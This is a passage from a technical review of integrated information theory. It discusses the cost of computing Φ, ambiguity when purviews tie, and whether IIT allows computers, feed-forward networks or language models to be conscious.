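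Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, counted the comparisons between repertoires and got a lower figure, 13ⁿ. From three to seven elements, 13ⁿ grows by a factor of about 29,000, and the measured time grew by a factor of 9,900. The 2018 formula allows a factor of 18 million. The measured times differ from that formula by a factor of about 1,900, not the 40 orders of magnitude that Hanson and Walker report. The formula can still be correct, because it is only an upper limit. Hanson and Walker's count is probably too low, because it includes ways of dividing the purview but not the mechanism.

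The number of candidate mechanisms to test depends on the number of elements, not the number of states. A system with 64 states has 63 candidate mechanisms if it consists of six binary elements, but only three if it consists of two eight-state elements. Memory use does depend on the number of states, because the extension stores the full matrix. Gomez and colleagues are therefore only partly right that the number of elements, rather than the number of states, limits the calculation. The last column of this table assumes eight bytes per matrix entry.

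| Ten elements with | System states | Entries in the full matrix | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 states each | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 8 MB |
| 3 states each | 59,049 | 3.5 billion | 28 GB |
| 4 states each | 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion | 8.8 TB |

A computer with 16 GB of memory could hold the matrix for at most nine three-state elements or seven four-state elements, and the program also needs room for working copies.

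IIT does not require the full matrix. In 2023, a PyPhi collaborator proposed using a separate table for each element. Ten four-state elements would then need at most 42 million entries, or 2,560 if each element had only three inputs. The repertoires would still be large, because a purview of all ten elements has more than a million states, and the program would have to evaluate that purview for each of 1,023 candidate mechanisms.

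### Faster approximations and bounds

Specifying which elements are connected lets PyPhi skip purviews that the missing connections make reducible, which saves time without losing accuracy. PyPhi also offers an approximation called "cut one", which tests only the cuts that separate a single element from the rest. For n elements, this reduces the number of cuts from about 2ⁿ to 2n. It shortens the seven-element analysis from 2.75 hours to 0.63 hours. The approximation can overestimate Φ but never underestimate it.

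For up to three elements, "cut one" is exact, since every possible cut isolates a single element. With four, it can greatly overestimate Φ. In the network of two separate copying pairs, every single-element cut causes a loss of 2, although the true Φ is 0. PyPhi would catch this case with a separate check for disconnected systems. If weak connections joined the pairs in both directions, that check would no longer detect the problem, and "cut one" would still give a value near 2.

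The assumption that cuts create no new mechanisms probably had little effect on the results for Gomez and colleagues' random networks. With three ternary elements, every candidate was already a mechanism, so a cut could not create another. With three binary elements, an average of 1.65 of the seven candidates were not mechanisms, so the assumption could have caused some error.

A formula for the highest possible Φ would at least show whether a result is large for its system. Hanson and Walker derived an upper bound of 2ⁿ⁻² × n(n + 1) for n binary elements under IIT 3.0. This bound is 6 for two elements, but the highest value they found among all 256 deterministic two-element systems was 1.5. Under the 2020 definition, a bound for multi-valued elements would also have to rise with the number of states, because exact copying gives a higher Φ when elements have more states.

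Researchers working with brain recordings often use substitutes for Φ that are easier to compute. *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (2015) introduced one called Φ*, which cannot be negative or exceed the information generated by the whole system. Earlier substitutes did not meet these requirements. Barrett and colleagues argue that such measures are proxies, not approximations, because no one can say how far they may be from Φ. In tests on simple models, different proxies often moved in opposite directions when the same parameter changed.

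### When Φ has more than one value

Under IIT 3.0, even an exact calculation may not give a single value of Φ, because several purviews can tie for the highest φ and the theory does not determine which one is the mechanism's cause or effect. The choice matters because tied purviews have different repertoires, and Φ in this version is a distance between cause-effect structures, which include those repertoires. Krohn and Ostwald illustrated the problem in *Computing Integrated Information* (2016), the preprint of their general formulation.

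Hanson and Walker modified PyPhi to follow every tied option. In one of their examples, an AND gate and an OR gate are both off, and each receives input from itself and the other. The AND gate's cause could be either gate or both, with a φ of 1/6 in each case. Ties like this give the system 83 possible values of Φ, including zero. Unmodified PyPhi returns one of them, 0.0903.

Of the ten small systems that Hanson and Walker examined, mostly from published studies, only one had a unique Φ. Three had both zero and positive values. A three-element model of the yeast cell cycle had 244 values between 0 and 0.83, but the original study had published only one, 0.09. The Fauré–Kaji version of the p53 network also had more than one value. This may be a more serious problem for IIT than for a general measure of complexity, because IIT identifies Φ with the level of consciousness. Barrett and Mediano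 argued in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (2019) that this identification is plausible only if Φ is always well defined.

The definition that Gomez and colleagues used avoids the ambiguity in Φ because it adds up φ values, and tied purviews have the same φ. However, Hanson and Walker report that a similar definition by Krohn and Ostwald gives the AND–OR system a Φ of zero, although each gate affects the other. A hand calculation with the 2020 settings also gives zero. Each gate's φ is the smaller of its cause and effect values, which is 0.277 for the AND gate (its cause) and 0.708 for the OR gate (its effect). Cutting the connection from the AND gate to the OR gate lowers the AND gate's effect value and the OR gate's cause value, but each is still the larger of that gate's two values, so neither φ changes and the cut causes no loss.

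PyPhi selects the largest of the tied purviews, but purviews of the same size can also tie, as they do in a network of three majority gates. Krohn and Ostwald's alternative of selecting the smallest has the same problem. Moon's proposal to discard all tied purviews again gives the AND–OR system a Φ of zero.

It is not known whether ties become more or less common as systems grow, or how adding states affects them. Hanson and Walker also argue that ties become more common in larger systems, but their argument depends on a counting error. They compare n! purviews with at most n⁴ possible values of φ. A system of n elements has only 2ⁿ − 1 purviews, and the number of possible probability distributions, from which they derive n⁴, grows much faster than they assume.

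IIT 4.0 has explicit rules for many ties. If two states tie as a system's cause or effect, Albantakis and colleagues select the one with the higher integrated information. If overlapping systems tie for the highest φₛ, they choose the next-best system that is unique. They acknowledge that a mechanism's effect state within a purview is not always unique. A tie between purviews could still change Φ, because the φ of a relation depends on the purviews' sizes and how many units they share. But φₛ does not depend on the mechanisms' purviews, so the choice between tied purviews no longer affects whether a system counts as conscious.

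## What this means for computers and neural networks

Gomez and colleagues analysed networks of at most four elements, with examples from cell biology, model neurons and random tables. They did not analyse any AI system, so any implications for computers are inferences, which depend on IIT's rules about what can count as an element.

### Why IIT looks at the hardware

A neural network running on a computer is a set of numbers that the machine stores and updates. IIT applies to the physical parts that hold and change those numbers, not to the numbers. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argued that a simulated brain is not conscious, however detailed the simulation, just as a simulated giant star does not bend space-time around the computer. The computer itself is as real as a brain, so we can still ask about its Φ. Tononi and Koch suspected that it would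 divide into many small systems with low Φ, because each part of a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), this would be true whatever software the computer ran.

An activation, the output value of one artificial neuron, is therefore not automatically an element. The computer may store it in one memory location and reuse that location for another neuron's value a moment later. Two neurons connected in the network's diagram may have no wire between them. Instead, the processor reads one neuron's value, does some arithmetic and writes the other's.

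### Feed-forward networks

In a feed-forward network, signals pass from each layer to the next and never back. If someone built such a network with a separate circuit for each neuron, its Φ would be zero whether the elements had two states or 256, because a cut from the last layer back to the earlier ones would remove nothing.

Two devices can do the same job even if only one has feedback. For example, a counter that steps through eight states can store its position in three binary elements. In ordinary binary code, the lowest digit flips at every step, and a higher digit flips only when all the digits below it are 1. Lower digits influence higher ones but not the reverse, so Φ is zero. In Gray code, which orders the states so that only one digit changes at each step, each digit's next value depends on both of the others. Every cut therefore removes connections, so Φ can be above zero.

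In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Campero, Shiller and colleagues reproduce a similar example from the IIT 4.0 paper, in which three systems each count eight inputs and then give an output. Two are irreducible and have the same φₛ but different values of Φ. The third has a φₛ of zero and splits into two smaller systems. Campero and colleagues also point out that a feed-forward network can implement any input–output function, so any behaviour of a system with feedback could also come from a system with a Φ of zero. For behaviour that extends over time, the feed-forward version needs more layers for each step, so it can become very large.

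Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are feed-forward while they compute each word. The results they store from earlier words also pass only from lower layers to higher ones. Information returns to the lower layers only through the chosen word, which becomes part of the next input. If someone built this whole loop in dedicated circuits, Φ could be above zero, but the feedback would be limited to one word at a time.

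A neural network's diagram is not enough to determine whether ordinary hardware running it integrates information. A processor running a feed-forward network has feedback in its clock and registers, so parts of it can have a φₛ above zero. Running a recurrent network on the same processor does not create physical loops between the artificial neurons.

### Four 8-bit values

Many AI systems can store values in eight bits, which gives each value 256 possible states. Treating four such values as 256-state elements would produce a system with 256⁴ = 2³² states, or about 4.3 billion, and a full matrix with 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ entries. Treating the same 32 bits as 32 binary elements would far exceed the practical limit of 10 to 12 such elements.

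| Description of the same 32 bits | Candidate mechanisms | Table entries | Memory at eight bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four 256-state elements, full matrix | 15 | 2⁶⁴ (18 billion billion) | 148 million TB |
| 32 binary elements, compact table | 4.3 billion | 2³⁷ (137 billion) | 1.1 TB |

The multi-valued description has far fewer mechanisms to test, but its table is 134 million times larger. Storing a separate table for each element would reduce it to 2⁴² entries, which still take up 35 TB. The full matrix for just two 8-bit values takes up 34 GB.

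The extension is more useful for very small systems with coarse values. Four 3-bit values have 4,096 joint states, and their matrix takes up 134 MB. The program would have to test 15 candidate mechanisms, compared with 4,095 if the same system were modelled as 12 binary elements. Multi-valued elements remove a restriction on modelling, but computing Φ for real AI hardware remains infeasible because large language models have billions of stored values and the chips that run them have billions of transistors.

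### Which units and states count

It is also doubtful whether a stored byte counts as a single element, because the memory cells that hold its eight bits normally don't affect one another, and IIT 4.0 requires the parts of a unit to interact.

*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for finding the correct units. A unit can be a single small part (a micro unit) or a group of them (a macro unit), and the right choice is the one that gives the whole system the highest φₛ. A macro unit must also be what *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* calls "maximally irreducible within", which means that the group's φₛ must be higher than that of any smaller system inside it.

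The rule also applies to the number of states and, as Barrett and colleagues note, to the length of the time step. Albantakis and colleagues define a macro unit as a set of micro units plus a mapping from their joint states to the macro unit's state. This mapping could have three possible results as easily as two. However, *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes IIT's model of a physical system as a set of binary units.

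An example from *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* suggests when a third state would add little. Two units, A and B, act like unreliable AND gates. If both are off, each turns on with probability p. If only A is on, B's probability rises to p + 0.01 and A's stays at p. A macro unit that counted how many of the two were on would have three states, but "one on" would have almost the same effect as "none on", so a two-state unit that was on only when both were on would lose very little.

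Two states are probably also right for ordinary logic circuits. The voltage on a wire varies continuously, but a gate responds the same way to any voltage within the low range, and likewise within the high range. Splitting these ranges into finer states tends to lower Φ. Some flash memory cells are better candidates for multi-valued elements, because they store two bits as one of four levels of charge.

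### A four-gate system and the computer that simulates it

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) tests the claim about hardware on a small model, in which a 117-unit computer simulates a target system of four binary logic gates, P, Q, R and S. The computer's data registers hold the simulated state of the gates, and its program registers hold the target's TPM. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among several inputs, combines the two to find the next state. Buffer units keep the result until the clock lets the data registers change.

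| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per step of the target | 1 | 8 |
| Irreducible as a whole | Yes | No (φₛ = 0) |
| Separate irreducible systems | 1 | 24 |
| Φ under IIT 4.0 | High for its size | At most 6 in each of the 24 |

The target and the computer go through the same sequence of states indefinitely, so they are functionally equivalent, but under IIT they differ completely. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the 24 small systems inside the computer include memory registers and the clock. IIT does not add up their Φ values, because each would be a separate entity. Findlay and colleagues then switched to a target that follows Rule 110, a simple updating rule capable of universal computation. The target's cause-effect structure changed substantially, but the computer's structures stayed simple and changed little.

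Analyzing 117 binary units exhaustively would be impossible, but Marshall and colleagues explain that the computer's bottlenecks, the few components that all its activity has to pass through, allow shortcuts in the calculation. The same bottlenecks make the computer reducible.

David Chalmers has asked why a higher-level description of the computer would not yield a higher Φ. The data registers follow the target's TPM exactly if one reads them only at every eighth update, and PyPhi would return the target's Φ if given that table. Campero and colleagues answer that Φ is low at every level of description, because shared components such as the processor carry out all the interactions between the simulated elements. Marshall and colleagues add that the computer's legitimate macro units do not correspond to the functions it performs. The table therefore correctly describes the registers' behaviour,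 but its elements are not units in IIT's sense.

Findlay and colleagues extend the result to larger computers by reasoning from the design. One could enlarge the computer to simulate any target, including the neurons of a brain, and the same bottlenecks would remain. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, go further and say that IIT's postulates are already enough to prove that present-day computers would not share our experience even if they could do everything we do. A calculation on 117 idealised units does not support so strong a claim. Modern processors run many operations in parallel on many cores, and no one has shown by calculation that they break up in the same way.

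The argument also applies only to conventional computers. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious. Marshall and colleagues therefore propose to analyse a model of a neuromorphic computer, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, while it simulates another system. They expect this analysis to be harder because a computer without bottlenecks doesn't allow the same shortcuts.

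### Calculating Φ from a language model's activations

A researcher could apply Onoda's method to a language model by grouping its activations, marking each group as on or off, and counting the transitions from one word to the next. PyPhi would accept the resulting table, but the table would be a poor basis for a claim about consciousness because the recorded transitions do not show what causes what.

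Suppose A and B are two activations that follow the text and do not affect each other. In some passages both stay on, in others both stay off, and in the rest they alternate, with one on whenever the other is off. In every passage, each activation takes the state the other had one step earlier. The observed transition table is therefore the same as for two elements that copy each other, and Φ is 2, although nothing connects A and B. If the researcher instead set A and B to each state independently of the text, as IIT requires, the apparent connection would disappear.

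Two other conditions are hard to meet. A language model's next activations depend on both the earlier words and the present activations, so a table based only on the present state leaves out much of what determines the next one. And if the groups come from different layers, lower ones influence higher ones within a single step, which IIT does not allow. A researcher could address both problems by including the stored results from earlier words and using a finer time step, but the system being analyzed would then have many more elements. The result would still describe the program and not the chip, though it might be a useful measure of how strongly parts of the network depend on one another.

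### The dispute with functionalists

Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that if IIT is true, this view must be false, because a conventional computer would be unconscious even while running a perfect simulation of a human brain.

Many functionalists find that hard to accept because of a thought experiment about gradual replacement. In it, surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with devices that respond to every input just as the neurons did. If each device is a separate physical unit with the same connections, the person can remain conscious according to IIT. But if the devices only relay signals to a central computer that works out the responses, then on Findlay and colleagues' reasoning the person's consciousness would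 shrink or disappear, even though the person would behave the same way and still report vivid experiences. Functionalists take this as a reason to reject IIT. Its defenders accept the conclusion, and Tononi and Boly describe such a case as "doing without being".

Functionalists can also question the comparison with a simulated star. Although a simulated star has no gravity, a simulated calculator does add, so the comparison works only if consciousness is more like gravity than like addition, which is the point in dispute.

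Another objection is that IIT can treat two systems differently when no test of their behaviour could show that it was right to do so. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) gives the example of two circuits, one with feedback and one without, that could operate the same electronic tollbooth. Their internal states correspond one to one, and, as with the counter above, whether there is feedback depends only on which three-bit codes the designer assigns to the eight states.

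IIT's proponents reply that researchers should test the theory on people, who are known to be conscious, and then extend it to other systems. Marshall and colleagues say that confidence in its conclusions about machines should depend on how well it does in those tests. This is a reasonable answer, but the tests rely heavily on people's reports of their experience. IIT's proponents therefore need to explain why such reports are good evidence when they come from a brain but not when they come from a computer simulating one. They answer that the two have different causal structures, but a functionalist will not accept that this difference is relevant.

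*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) looks for a position between the two. It keeps the idea that computation matters but requires the computational properties to belong to the physical system itself, not to an observer's description of it.

### What Barrett and colleagues accept and reject

Barrett and colleagues credit IIT with an account of how a grid-like network of neurons could produce the experience of space, and how a one-way chain could produce the sense of time passing. They also find brain-stimulation experiments encouraging. A magnetic pulse to the brain produces a varied response that spreads across the cortex when people are awake, and a more uniform, local response when they are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. IIT predicts this difference, but so do weaker versions of the theory and, arguably, some of its rivals.

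Barrett and colleagues also defend IIT against a well-known objection about hardware. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that the Φ of a large grid of logic gates increases without limit as the grid grows, even if every gate is inactive. They reply that, according to IIT, such a grid would have only an unchanging experience of empty space, so a high Φ should not be equated with rich consciousness. They acknowledge that it may still seem odd for the grid to be conscious at all.

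They reject the idea that anyone can yet calculate Φ for a real physical system. They write that researchers have applied the theory only to toy models with binary units. They overlook the multi-valued networks of Gomez and colleagues, but those are toy models too. Calculating Φ for a real system would require comparing every possible division into components, time steps and states, including parts smaller than a logic gate. Their objection about systems in which earlier states also matter applies if even one of these descriptions has such memory.

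This problem also affects computers. Described gate by gate, a clocked chip has almost no memory in this sense, because its next state depends on its present state and inputs. But if a coarser description records only whether an eight-state counter is in its lower or upper half, the counter's next recorded state depends on how long it has been in that half. If Barrett and colleagues are right, IIT does not yet assign a definite Φ to any real computer, which equally undermines a proof that computers are unconscious and a claim that they are conscious.

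### IIT in assessments of AI consciousness

Recent surveys treat IIT as a separate kind of reason to doubt AI consciousness. Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to consciousness in digital AI and place IIT in their strongest category, for arguments that such consciousness is impossible. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes that the properties IIT relies on are neither computational nor distinctively biological. IIT therefore fits poorly into assessments that assume computational functionalism and check an AI system for a list of functional features.

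*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption. It describes a system at five levels: its behaviour, its computations, its intrinsic causal structure, its organisation as an organism, and its relation to its environment. Users judge how likely each level is to be the one that matters for consciousness, and a statistical model combines those judgements with evidence about the system. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on those judgements and on how one reads the evidence. Chandaria and colleagues warn that this range shows how sensitive the method is to its assumptions and is not an estimate of the true probability.

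In a weighted average of this kind, IIT's effect depends on how much one trusts the theory. Someone who gives intrinsic causal structure a 30% weight, and is certain that a conventional chip has too little of it, could still arrive at an overall probability of consciousness as high as 70%.
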